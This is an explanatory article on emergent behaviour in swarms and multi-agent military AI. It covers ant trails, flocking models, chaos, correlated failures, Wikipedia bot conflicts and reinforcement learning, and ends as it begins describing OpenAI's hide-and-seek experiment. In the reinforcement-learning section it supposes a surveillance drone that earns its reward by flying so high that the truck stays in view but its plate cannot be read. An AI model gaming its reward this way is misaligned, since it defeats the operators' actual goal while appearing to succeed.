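# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent military AI systems: what the term means and why it worries critics

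## What is emergent behaviour in a group of military machines?

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions among the members and that nobody programmed into any one of them. Scientists who study insects, storms and markets use the term. It entered the debate over military robots because armed forces want drones, vehicles and boats that coordinate with one another. Militaries hope that such groups will adapt quickly and keep working after losses, while critics fear that nobody can predict or control what a group of armed machines will do. An ant colony is the usual example, and a good one, because its behaviour is simple enough to trace from start to finish.

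An ant colony can settle on the shortest path to food although no ant compares paths. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg described this effect in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (1989). A 1997 review of self-organisation in social insects by Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues explains it with a bridge that splits into two branches between nest and food. Ants lay a scent, or pheromone, as they walk and tend to follow it. If the branches are equally long, the first ants pick at random. When a few more happen to take one branch, its scent grows a little stronger and draws more ants, and soon that branch carries most of the traffic. If one branch is shorter, the ants that take it both ways get home first, so it holds extra scent just as the next foragers set out. The scent also evaporates, and *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* explains that it fades first on a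 long route, which gets fewer passes because ants need longer to cross it.

*Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* (Garnier, Combe and colleagues, 2013) used robots to show that ants would not need a sense of geometry to find the shortest path through the maze it tested. Each of the ten robots was a cube about two centimetres across with 368 bytes of working memory. Its program made it wander, turn away from obstacles and turn towards brighter light. A camera overhead tracked the robots, and a projector cast a slowly fading trail of blue light behind each one in place of scent. The maze offered seven routes from start to target, the shortest 86 centimetres long and the longest 178. No robot could measure a route or detect that it had come to a fork. In all thirty hour-long trials, fifteen in each of two maze layouts, the group ended on the shortest path.

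The shortest path comes from the robots, the trails and the corridors acting on one another, and it appears nowhere in the robots' program. Garnier and colleagues note that without the trails, the robots simply spread out through the maze. The surroundings also matter. In the team's computer model of the experiment, changing the angles of the forks while keeping the trails raised the number of completed trips by nearly half.

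Writers on military ethics often add a clause about prediction to the definition. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, quotes a definition under which emergent behaviour "cannot easily be predicted or extrapolated from the behavior of those individual parts". Read strictly, this concerns prediction from the parts alone, so the group may still be predictable in other ways. Anyone who had watched the first ten robot trials would have expected the shortest path in the eleventh. Trusilo makes the similar point that a single drone may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable.

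### Complex systems and complex adaptive systems

Ant colonies are one example of what scientists call complex systems. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025), a study of how complexity science shaped military robotics, describes a complex system as a network of many independent parts that interact simultaneously and non-linearly. Non-linear means that effects are not proportional to their causes.

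Termite workers drop soil pellets that carry pheromone, and the scent draws other workers to drop theirs in the same spot. With too few workers, the scent fades before the next one arrives and the pellets lie scattered. Above a critical number, the workers build pillars. Bonabeau and colleagues stress that this happens because the group is bigger, without any termite needing to behave differently. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes two such abrupt changes in ants that can reach two food sources. As more ants leave the nest, they go from wandering randomly to following one trail to one source, and later, when that source gets crowded, to following a trail to each.

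Two kinds of feedback drive these changes. Positive feedback amplifies whatever has started, as when scent attracts ants that lay more scent. Negative feedback limits it, as when food or foragers run out or a crowd blocks the way. Most of a colony's interesting behaviour comes from the balance between the two. The interactions are all local, since each ant responds to the scent and neighbours it meets and has no view of the whole colony.

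A complex adaptive system is a network of interacting agents that change their behaviour in response to one another and their surroundings. Hälterlein reports that complexity scientists count swarms among these systems. The term "adaptive" applies both to systems that learn, and so revise their own rules, and to systems whose rules are fixed. Garnier's robots respond to one another from moment to moment but keep the same rules for the whole hour. A group with fixed rules can still adapt as a group, in that its traffic shifts when conditions change.

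### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers divide emergence into a weak and a strong kind, roughly according to whether someone who knew every rule in every machine could work out what the group will do. The background to the modern discussion is a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, "More Is Different". Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. In his view, large collections of particles have properties of their own, and scientists need new concepts to understand them.

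*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the weak kind exactly. In a system whose parts change from one moment to the next according to a rule, a state of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. Simulating means applying the rule to every part, then applying it again to the result, and so on until the moment in question.

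Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of squares, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead square comes alive only if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live square survives only if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Some patterns are easy to predict. For example, a two-by-two block of live squares never changes. But a pattern of five squares called the R pentomino spreads irregularly, leaving debris behind and throwing off small travelling figures. Bedau reports that nobody knew how to find out whether it would grow for ever except by running the game. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in an area of 51 by 109 squares.

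In Bedau's account, even an infinitely fast calculator would have to go through the steps, though it would finish sooner. Yet the result is fully derivable, so anyone who has the rule and all the external conditions can in principle predict it with certainty. In a closed system like the Game of Life, those conditions are just the starting pattern, but in an open system they include everything that comes in from outside while the system runs. For a group of drones, that means wind, radio interference and the enemy, which is one reason a commander may only be able to estimate the odds of an outcome even when the drones follow fixed rules.

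Strong emergence is the far bolder idea that the whole has a causal power of its own, which acts downward on the parts and does not come from their combined activity. This power cannot be derived from the parts even in principle, so no simulation of them would reveal it. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, which were by then about twenty-five years old. Other philosophers take it more seriously. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, sets out both a weak form, compatible with the view that everything is physical, and a strong one. Philosophers also dispute whether Bedau's weak emergence describes the world or only the limits of what people can work out. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the second view as an objection and defends the first.

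The military debate does not depend on settling these disputes, because it needs only weak emergence. Critics worry that people may have to run an armed drone swarm to find out what it does, and that a trial run does not reproduce the conditions of war. This concern does not require the drones to acquire any power beyond what their programs and the laws of physics give them. It also makes no difference to a commander whether simulation is necessary because of nature itself or because of human limitations.

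Bedau's definition is stricter than ordinary usage in that it excludes any behaviour that can be derived without simulation. Some group behaviour can be derived this way. Researchers have equations for the average flow of ants, for example, that reproduce the jumps from no trail to one trail to two. Engineers still call such behaviour emergent. Bedau also allows looser versions of the definition, such as one covering states that could be derived without simulation, but only in vastly more steps than a person could grasp. It is therefore sensible to treat weak emergence in machines as a matter of degree, and to ask how much a given swarm must be run to learn what it will do.

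### Malfunction, randomness and language models

Emergent behaviour can go wrong even when every part does what its specification requires, which distinguishes it from a malfunction. Bonabeau and colleagues describe Argentine ants that keep using the long branch of a bridge after an experimenter opens a shorter one. Their scent on the long branch is already too strong for them to switch, though nothing is wrong with any individual ant. Colonies can get stuck on a poor food source in the same way. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012), in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, found that crowding at the feeder keeps a colony flexible by pushing foragers elsewhere. This interaction corrects the colony's behaviour without any change to the individual ants.

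Malfunction and emergent behaviour can combine. One drone might malfunction and broadcast a false position because of a broken sensor. If forty working drones then swerve to avoid it and scatter over a town, the scattering is emergent.

Emergence is also different from randomness. The Game of Life is full of emergent patterns even though it involves no chance, and a coin toss is random without being emergent. Chance can still play a part at the start. On a bridge with equal branches, ants end up crowding onto one branch because they follow scent, but chance determines which one.

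A third confusion is recent and concerns only the wording. Since about 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues popularised the phrase, researchers have used "emergent abilities" to mean skills that larger language models show and smaller ones do not. This compares single models of different sizes and involves no interaction between agents, so evidence for or against such abilities has little bearing on swarms. If engineers put language models in charge of individual drones, the group could show emergent behaviour in the sense used here, but that behaviour would come from the drones reacting to one another.

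### Agents, swarms and autonomous weapon systems

An agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts. Military agents include drones, vehicles, boats and software. Two or more agents whose choices affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether they cooperate or fight.

A swarm is something narrower: a group of robots that coordinate among themselves by local sensing and messages, without a central controller directing each one. *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?* (2017) puts the point in terms of insects, saying that an ant colony has no "brain" ant. Roboticists commonly test for a swarm with five criteria from Brambilla and co-authors' 2013 review *Swarm robotics*:

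1. The robots are autonomous.
2. They are situated in an environment, which they can act upon.
3. Their sensing and communication are local.
4. They have no access to central control or to global information.
5. They cooperate on a task.

*Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) applies the list to a small fleet of boats. Each boat could sense and signal up to 40 metres, but the boats could be more than 200 metres apart, so no boat could sense the whole group. The researchers tested the same controller on groups of four to eight boats and saw similar behaviour at each size. They also removed boats mid-task to check that the rest could carry on.

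A drone light show looks more like a swarm than those boats did, but it is usually not one. In a typical show, designers work out every flight path beforehand on a central computer, and each drone follows its own path by satellite positioning. The picture in the sky is a property of the group, but the designers planned it. Such a show fails the test on central control, and its drones need not react to their neighbours. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots fail the earlier test, on autonomy. Hälterlein places that arrangement at one end of a spectrum and keeps the word "swarm" for the other end, where the robots organise themselves. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggests "proto-swarm" for a simultaneous attack by many systems that do not coordinate with one another. News reports call all of these swarms, so it is hard to tell from a headline whether emergence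 could have played any part.

Policy writers also use the word "swarm" more widely than roboticists do. Verbruggen lists four ways to organise a swarm. Under centralised control, one leader commands every unit. Under hierarchical coordination, orders pass down through layers. Under coordination by consensus, the units divide tasks among themselves, for instance by a vote or an auction. Under emergent coordination, each unit simply responds to the units around it. Many roboticists would not call the first two swarms, but Verbruggen includes them because diplomats do. The method of coordination matters for the critics' argument because the less a central planner settles in advance, the more the group's behaviour depends on interaction between the units.

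An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A single munition that picks its own target qualifies, even though it is not a swarm. Some swarms only take photographs and so are not weapons, although Verbruggen points out that their pictures may lead to a deadly strike. Critics object most to groups that both coordinate among themselves and choose what to attack.

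### Where emergence can arise

Emergence requires agents that react to one another, but they can come from different manufacturers or fight on opposing sides. A military may therefore encounter it in three settings.

Roboticists study emergent behaviour within a single swarm, where one team has all the code. That team can simulate the whole group and change a rule if it dislikes the result.

Emergence can also arise between friendly systems that different teams built separately. Suppose a navy buys a drone swarm from one company and an automatic jammer from another. The drones spread out when their radio links weaken. The jammer raises its power when it detects unfamiliar transmitters spread over a wider area. Each system passes its own tests, but together they form a loop in which jamming scatters the drones and the scattered drones set off more jamming. Neither company wrote that behaviour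 or could have found it by testing its own product alone.

Emergent behaviour can also arise when opposing systems meet. If two patrols of armed drones each have a rule to close up and advance when the other side does, they could rush at each other without an order from either government. Hälterlein notes that writers on escalation, the intensifying of a conflict, already point to interactions within and between swarms as a source of unpredictable events.

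Bedau's definition helps explain why these cases differ in difficulty. Simulating a group requires the rules for all its parts. One team has all the rules for a single swarm. The rules for separately built friendly systems may be spread across several contractors, who could be made to share them. In a clash with an enemy, the enemy keeps its own rules secret. A military that has thoroughly tested its own swarm has therefore dealt with the easiest of the three cases.

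### How the idea entered military thought

Complexity science took shape in the early 1980s, and its vocabulary reached military planners in the 1990s through the doctrine of network-centric warfare. Arthur Cebrowski, a US Navy admiral, and John Garstka set out the doctrine in 1998. They proposed linking sensors, commanders and weapons in one network so that scattered units would share a picture of the battle and could coordinate from the bottom up, or "self-synchronise". By 2003 James Moffat had written a book on the connection, *Complexity Theory and Network Centric Warfare*.

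John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, introduced the idea of the swarm. Their "Swarming and the Future of Conflict" (2000) describes a way of fighting in which many small, dispersed units converge on a target from all directions, strike, disperse and gather to strike again. They expected it to come after the older forms of melee, massed formation and manoeuvre. They had in mind units made up mostly of people with good communications, and they wanted commanders to keep a view of the whole. Robots became central to the idea later. In 2014 Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published a report on "the coming swarm", in which he said swarms would bring more mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to the battlefield. By 2021, according to figures Hälterlein cites, at least eleven states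 had announced research programmes on military swarms.

In *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Complex Systems Design*, a thesis supported by Australia's defence science organisation, Ryan (2007) complains that authors in the field define terms such as emergence by intuition or example, if at all. He calls "edge of chaos" the most misleading catchphrase. Hälterlein still uses it to describe the attempt to give a swarm enough freedom to be useful but not so much that it becomes dangerous.

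Hälterlein's central claim is that a robot swarm modelled on nature inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their strengths. The mechanism is clear at least for trail-following. The scent that leads ants to the shorter of two branches also keeps them on the longer one if the shorter one opens late. Garnier's robots copied little from ants beyond the trail, and Garnier and colleagues observe that such a group could get locked into a loop if enough robots reinforced a wrong turn.

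## How can machines with fixed rules be unpredictable as a group?

A machine is deterministic if it always gives the same output from exactly the same input and starting state. A forecast is probabilistic if it gives a range of possible outcomes, each with a likelihood. A deterministic machine may still need a probabilistic forecast, because the forecast depends on what the observer knows in advance. For example, a pocket calculator is deterministic, but an observer who cannot see which keys its owner presses can only give odds on the number it will display.

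The commander of a drone swarm is in much the same position as that observer. Each drone may run a program as fixed as the calculator's, but much of its input is the other drones' positions and messages, and nobody knows all of that beforehand, even with only two drones.

### Two drones and one message

Drone A is at 0 on a line marked in kilometres, and drone B is at 10. There are targets at 6 and −7, and a protected site, such as a hospital, at 3. Both drones run the same program. Each claims the nearest free target over a shared radio channel. The first claim to arrive wins, and the other drone takes the remaining target. The target at 6 is the nearer one for both drones, so both claim it, and the result depends on whose message arrives first.

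| First claim to arrive | A flies | B flies | Drones over the hospital | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0 to 6 | 10 to −7 | 2 | 23 km |
| B's | 0 to −7 | 10 to 6 | 0 | 11 km |

Neither program makes random choices. An investigator with a log of the message times could replay the flight and get the same result every time. But before the flight, an engineer knows only that both claims will go out at about the same moment, and a few milliseconds decide which arrives first. If A's claim arrived first in 30% of past trials, the engineer can forecast a 30% chance that two drones cross the hospital and a 70% chance that none does.

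Testing the drones one at a time would give the wrong idea of how they behave together. On its own, A always crosses the hospital on its way to the target at 6, and B never does. When they fly together, each sometimes crosses it and sometimes does not.

If ten drones send claims simultaneously, the messages can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders (10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1). But many of these orders lead to the same result, because the order of two drones' claims doesn't matter if the drones never compete for a target. A computer could also test a rule this simple with every order. With twenty drones there are about 2.4 quintillion orders, which is too many to run, so an engineer would test a random sample and report how often drones flew over the hospital.

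A small change to the rule removes most of the problem. Suppose the drones wait half a second, collect all the claims, and give each disputed target to the nearest drone that claimed it. B is closer to the target at 6, so B gets it whichever message came first, and neither drone crosses the hospital. The drones still affect each other's choices, but timing now matters only when a message misses the deadline, which is rare.

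### Where the uncertainty comes from

A planner cannot know the exact starting state or the exact message timing. Suppose the planner believes A is at 0, but it is really at −1. A is then closer to the target at −7, so the drones claim different targets and neither crosses the hospital, however the radio performs. A's choice of target changes at −0.5. An error of ten metres in A's position is therefore harmless at 0 but can change the outcome if A is close to −0.5.

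Sensors add new errors throughout the flight. A drone that measures the distance to its neighbour ten times a second gets ten slightly different readings and may react to each. Messages and reactions also take time, so a drone is always responding to where its neighbours were a moment ago. *Order-Disorder Transition and Phase Separation in Delay Vicsek Model* (Horton and Holubec, 2025) lists the phantom traffic jam as one of the best-known effects of such delays. Each driver brakes a little late, and a jam forms although nothing is blocking the road.

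Terrain affects which drones can sense each other. A ridge that weakens B's signal would give A the first claim. The ridge does not change from day to day, but its effect depends on where and how high the drones are flying.

An adversary poses a different problem because it can choose the most harmful outcome. Anyone who worked out the claiming rule could jam B for a fraction of a second and send both drones over the hospital every time. The 30% figure from past trials would then be useless. Ryan gives an older example, the Third Battle of Ypres in the First World War. Allied guns fired a year's production of shells in nineteen days to break open the German line, but the shelling also revealed where the attack would come, so the defenders had their reserves in place.

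Finally, the rules may be random. Programmers sometimes build in chance, for example to break ties or to make a search pattern hard to anticipate. Ryan's computer model of a terrorist campaign works this way. A terrorist has a 10% chance of recruiting a neighbouring civilian, and a planted bomb has a 20% chance of exploding on each turn. The bomber needs three turns to get clear, so the chance of dying in the blast is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. One run of such a model is weak evidence of what is typical, and Ryan ran his twenty times. Agents that learn add another source of uncertainty, since their rules can change.

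Planners can do more about some of these sources of unpredictability than others. Engineers can measure noise, delay and terrain and assign probabilities to them, and they know the probabilities in a random rule because they wrote it, but nobody can reliably predict how an enemy will change tactics after watching the swarm.

### Reynolds's three flocking rules

Computer animators met group behaviour of this kind long before the military did. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of every bird. He gave each simulated bird, which he called a "boid", three rules in decreasing order of priority:

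1. Collision avoidance: avoid hitting nearby flockmates.
2. Velocity matching: try to match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Flock centring: try to stay close to nearby flockmates.

Each boid responds only to those near it. The first two rules complement each other, since a boid that matches its neighbours' speed and direction is unlikely to hit them soon. The boids form a flock even though they have no leader and none of the rules describes a flock.

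The model has no explicit noise term, as the online teaching page *boids explorer* points out, yet Reynolds could not tell from the rules and starting conditions how a simulation would go. He found this charming at first but less so as deadlines approached, and complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own". He could count on the boids to flock, at least once he had balanced the rules, but he could not predict where the flock would go. The motion depends sensitively on the balance of the rules, according to *boids explorer*.

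### The Vicsek model and the effect of noise

In 1995 a group of physicists stripped flocking down to one rule, which made it possible to measure how much disturbance a flock can take. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated particles that all move at the same constant speed. At each step, every particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a fixed radius, itself included, and adds a random error:

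θᵢ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθᵢ

Here θᵢ is the heading of particle i, ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average heading within radius r at time t, and Δθᵢ is the error. The computer draws the error at random from the range −η/2 to η/2, so η (eta) sets the amount of noise. At the maximum η of 2π, a full circle, a particle's new heading does not depend on its neighbours. After each update, the particle moves forward a fixed distance and the cycle repeats.

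To measure how well the group is aligned, the researchers add up all the velocities as arrows and divide the length of the result by what it would be if everyone flew the same way:

vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ| / (n × v)

Here n is the number of particles and v is their common speed. Physicists call vₐ an order parameter. If four drones all fly north, it equals 1. If three fly north and one flies south, it is 0.5. If two fly north and two fly south, it is 0. For a large group with random headings, it is close to 0.

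At low noise and high density, the particles end up moving together. In one run that Vicsek and colleagues picture, 300 particles with errors of up to about 3 degrees to either side all moved in roughly the same direction. In a somewhat less crowded run with errors of up to 57 degrees, they moved almost at random. For a lower density, the researchers put the critical noise at η = 2.9, or errors of up to 83 degrees to either side at every step. Above that level, a very large group loses its common direction. A flock can therefore stay aligned despite large individual errors, provided that its members keep averaging their neighbours' directions.

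Researchers took longer to establish what happens near the critical noise. Vicsek and colleagues, whose largest runs had 10,000 particles, concluded that order fades gradually as noise approaches the critical value. Grégoire and Chaté, in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, simulated larger groups and found a sudden jump. They argued that the change had looked gradual only because the earlier groups were too small. Vicsek's group disputed this, and *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (2007) returned to the question with a longer study. More recent work supports the sudden jump, at least for large groups of finite size.

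Horton and Holubec's simulations of 131,072 particles over a million steps show most clearly how a small change in noise can change the behaviour of the whole group. Without delays, the threshold lay at errors of about 86 degrees to either side. Just below it, dense bands of aligned particles travel through a disordered background, and the group keeps an overall direction that it loses just above the threshold. At the threshold itself, the group switches back and forth between a more ordered and a less ordered state, even though the rules and noise stay the same. A swarm operating slightly below such a threshold could lose its common heading if its sensors got slightly worse or the wind became gustier.

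Horton and Holubec also found that when particles react to old information, the group keeps some common direction at higher noise. With the longest delay they report, during which a particle travels two and a half times its sensing radius, the noise threshold for losing that direction rose from 86 to about 122 degrees. They suggest that delay lets the particles average out brief disturbances. However, long delays also made the fully ordered flock break up into bands at lower noise. Whether slow messages help or harm a swarm therefore depends on which kind of order its operators need.

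In small groups, order declines smoothly as noise rises, so a trial with forty drones could miss an abrupt loss of order that would occur in a far larger swarm. If that abrupt loss occurs only among thousands of particles, it is no threat to forty drones. Whether the decline is abrupt also depends on the type of error. In Grégoire and Chaté's simulations of about 2,000 particles, order declined smoothly when particles turned imprecisely but abruptly when they misjudged their neighbours.

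These idealised particles cannot collide, and they move in a box whose opposite edges join up, so the angles don't apply directly to real drones. The general pattern is more useful. Far from the threshold, it is easy to forecast whether the group will be aligned, even though every member behaves partly at random. It is harder to forecast which direction an aligned group will take, because nothing in the model favours one over another.

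### How small errors grow

A forecast can fail even without noise. Suppose a planner knows a drone's position to within 0.0001 units, and interactions within the swarm double the error at every step. After ten steps the error is about 0.1, and after 13 it is 0.8, which is as large as the quantity the planner was trying to predict. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only ten steps.

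Mathematicians call this sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is the hallmark of chaos. They measure it with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny difference between two copies of a system grows:

λ = (1/t) × ln(difference at time t / difference at the start), over a very long time t

Errors grow exponentially when λ is positive and shrink when it is negative. If an error doubles at every step, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69.

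Fixed rules can produce this growth without randomness. *Flocking at the edge of chaos* (Bhattacharya and Chakraborty, 2015) simulated a flock of 512 members with no noise. Spring-like forces keep the members near a preferred spacing. Each member responds to its m nearest neighbours on the side facing the flock's centre and up to m on the other side. The paper reports λ for different values of m. The last column of the table divides ln(10,000), about 9.2, by the paper's values of λ to give the time an error of 0.0001 takes to reach order one. One unit of time is how long a member takes to fly the preferred spacing.

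| Neighbours on each side (m) | Error growth rate (λ) | Time until an error of 0.0001 reaches order one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 33 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 54 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 115 |

For drones flying 20 metres apart at 10 metres a second, one unit would be two seconds. A detailed forecast would fail after about eleven seconds in the first row and nearly four minutes in the last.

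The errors grow because neighbours keep changing. When one of a member's neighbours drifts slightly and is no longer among the nearest on its side, another takes its place, and the force on that member suddenly changes in size and direction. The new force tends to push the lost neighbour further away, so the original arrangement does not come back. As with the drones' claims near −0.5, a tiny difference in position changes who reacts to whom. With more neighbours, each replacement matters less, because the member averages over all of them.

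The flock as a whole can remain orderly while this happens. With five neighbours on each side, it moved at a nearly constant 99.7% of its members' preferred speed, although errors in the members' positions and velocities still grew exponentially. With one or two neighbours on each side, it never acquired a common direction. A commander may therefore be unable to predict where a particular drone will be in five minutes, even if the swarm's overall speed is steady.

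Coupling can also keep errors from growing. Miranda-Filho, Sobral and colleagues (2020), in *Lyapunov exponent in the Vicsek model*, found an exponent of zero for the Vicsek model without noise, which means small differences did not grow exponentially. With a little noise, while the group was still aligned, there was little or no exponential growth. Errors grew strongly only at high noise, where the common heading had broken down. The simulation was fairly small, with 1,024 particles, so the exact link between order and error growth remains tentative. The Vicsek model without noise and Bhattacharya and Chakraborty's flock both follow fixed rules, but only the latter is chaotic.

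### Independent and correlated failures

A group can be very predictable even when its individual members are not. If a hundred drones each have a 90% chance of completing their task, independently of one another, 90 will succeed on average. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average, is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1), which is 3. About 95% of missions will end with between 84 and 96 successes, and the chance of fewer than 70 is below one in a million. A commander can therefore plan around the total with confidence without knowing which drones will fail.

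This changes if the drones tend to fail together. Suppose the correlation between any two of them is 0.3, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. The average is still 90, but the standard deviation rises to √(9 × (1 + 99 × 0.3)), or about 16.6.

These numbers could arise if an enemy jammer works on one mission in ten. Each drone succeeds about 95% of the time on the other nine missions, but only about 41% of the time when the jammer works. The average is 90 successes per mission, but a commander almost never sees a total of 90, because most missions bring about 95 successes and one in ten brings only about 41.

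Adding drones does not solve this problem. With 10,000 independent drones, the standard deviation falls from 3% of the swarm to 0.3%, but with a correlation of 0.3, it stays above 16% regardless of the swarm's size.

Correlated failure does not have to be emergent, since a hundred drones with the same software bug may fail together without exchanging a message. But interaction is also a powerful source of correlation. Each of the two drones near the hospital, for example, crosses it in 30% of flights. If they did so independently, both would cross in 9% of flights. Because one message determines both routes, both cross in 30% of flights and neither crosses in the other 70%.

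Interaction can also reduce the spread. If drones take over tasks from neighbours that have failed, one drone's failure makes another's success more likely, so their outcomes are negatively correlated. Even a correlation of −0.005 between each pair would cut the standard deviation for a hundred drones from 3 to about 2.1.

Armies have relied on unpredictable individuals before. Ryan gives the example of horses, which armies used for more than five thousand years. Nobody could predict a horse's behaviour in detail, but riders learned the conditions under which horses behave well. Relying on them was reasonable as long as one horse's fright did not spread to the others, as it does in a stampede.

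Emergent behaviour can therefore be predictable. Garnier's ant-like robots were tightly coupled through their trails of light, yet their choice of path was easy to predict. A group's predictability depends on whether the coupling between its parts corrects or amplifies differences, and whether it spreads or contains failures.

### Wikipedia's editing bots

Simple programs have undone one another's work on Wikipedia, though the problem was smaller than the first reports suggested. Volunteers write bots, programs that fix links, correct spelling or remove vandalism, and many bots edit the same articles. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page, in thirteen language editions over roughly the encyclopedia's first ten years. On the English edition, bots reverted other bots an average of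 105 times each, while human editors reverted other humans an average of three times. Some pairs of bots continued reverting each other for years, typically about a month apart. The researchers concluded that bots interact "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans".

The comparison with humans is less striking than it sounds, because bots edit far more. About 2 in every 1,000 edits by bots on English Wikipedia reverted another bot, while the equivalent figure for humans was 79. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreements were a small share of the bots' activity. They also believe the conflict they observed has ended, since most of it involved links between language editions, which Wikipedia began to manage centrally in 2013.

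A more serious objection is that most of the reverts were not fights. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis with a newer, more detailed dataset and examined what the bots were doing. One supposed fight involved two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot. Human editors renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States and later changed the name back. Each time, a bot updated an old link to point to the current title. The second update restored the earlier version of the page and so counted as a revert, but both bots were doing the same job correctly. In articles on the English edition, 93.2% of the reverts between bots got no response from the other bot. Geiger and Halfaker could identify only 1.39% as part of real conflicts, though they think there were probably others.

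In one real conflict, Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form, while FrescoBot shortened such links wherever it found them. Every month or two FrescoBot shortened the links, and Mathbot restored the long ones at its next daily update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, through 41 reverts, until somebody noticed and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem.

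A faster case began in July 2016, when a bug made CyberBot II delete part of a reference instead of adding a link to an archived copy. AnomieBOT, which was built to repair broken references, worked as intended and restored the text, but CyberBot II removed it again. The two bots reverted each other 41 times in four days on one article, and 396 times across fifteen articles.

Anyone who had read Mathbot's and FrescoBot's programs side by side could have foreseen an endless loop, because nothing about it was random. Nobody did, because different people ran the two bots and had no reason to compare them. A navy that buys its drones from one company and its jammer from another is in the same situation. The remedy is better knowledge of how both systems work, not more computing power or more precise sensors.

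*Forget about 'killer robots'*, a 2017 World Economic Forum essay by one of the researchers behind the original Wikipedia study, draws a much broader conclusion and extends the findings to armed machines. It claims that unpredictability "increases exponentially as you add more and more individuals". It also argues that only differences between human editors can explain why bots were efficient on German Wikipedia but quarrelsome on Portuguese Wikipedia. But Tsvetkova and colleagues report that this gap disappears after adjusting for how much more the Portuguese bots edit.

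The exponential claim does not hold in general either. The number of ways a group's members could interact does grow very quickly with its size, as with the millions of message orders for ten drones. But when drones act independently, the share that succeeds becomes easier to forecast as their number rises. An extra drone makes a swarm harder to predict when it can divert or disable the others, as a second drone did near the hospital.

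## What changes when the machines learn?

The boids, the Vicsek particles and Wikipedia's bots all follow rules that a person wrote. If two bots keep undoing each other's edits, someone can read their programs and find the cause. Machines that learn are harder to check this way, because nobody writes their rules and the rules may not exist in a readable form.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to raise its reward, a score engineers give it for how well it is doing. At first it acts more or less at random. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the agent senses into an action, or into odds for several possible actions. The policy is usually a neural network, a formula with very many adjustable values.

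The engineers choose the goal but not the method. A drone that earns points for keeping a truck in view might learn to follow it. It might also learn to climb so high that the truck can hardly leave the picture, which earns just as many points but makes the number plate impossible to read.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, and each is part of the others' environment. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that the same action in the same observed situation can bring a different result later because the other agents have changed their policies. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

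Suppose a patrol drone guards a fence with a north gap and a south gap, and an intruder learns which gap to use. The intruder starts by going north 80% of the time, so the drone learns to wait there and catches 80% of attempts. But the intruder's successes all come from the south, so it learns to go there 90% of the time, and the drone's catch rate falls to 10% even though neither the drone nor the fence has changed. The drone then learns to wait in the south, and the intruder drifts back north. If each side picked a gap by tossing a coin, the drone would catch half the attempts and neither side could do better by changing. Two learners may circle around that solution without ever settling on it.

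The same difficulty arises beyond this simple example. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), non-stationarity invalidates the mathematical guarantees that standard single-learner methods will converge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, gives the example of Q-learning. This classic method finds the best policy for a lone agent under modest conditions, but it can cycle instead of converging when several agents use it. The report also cites work in which learning becomes chaotic more often as the number of agents grows. Most of that research concerns small abstract games, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the leading AI systems of the time.

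When a team of ten drones shares one reward, it is also hard to tell which of them earned it, so a drone that did nothing useful may learn to repeat its behaviour.

### OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

A game of hide-and-seek is the best-known demonstration of what competing learners can come up with. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes games between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders scored +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of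 them. The seekers scored the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far outside the arena and earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

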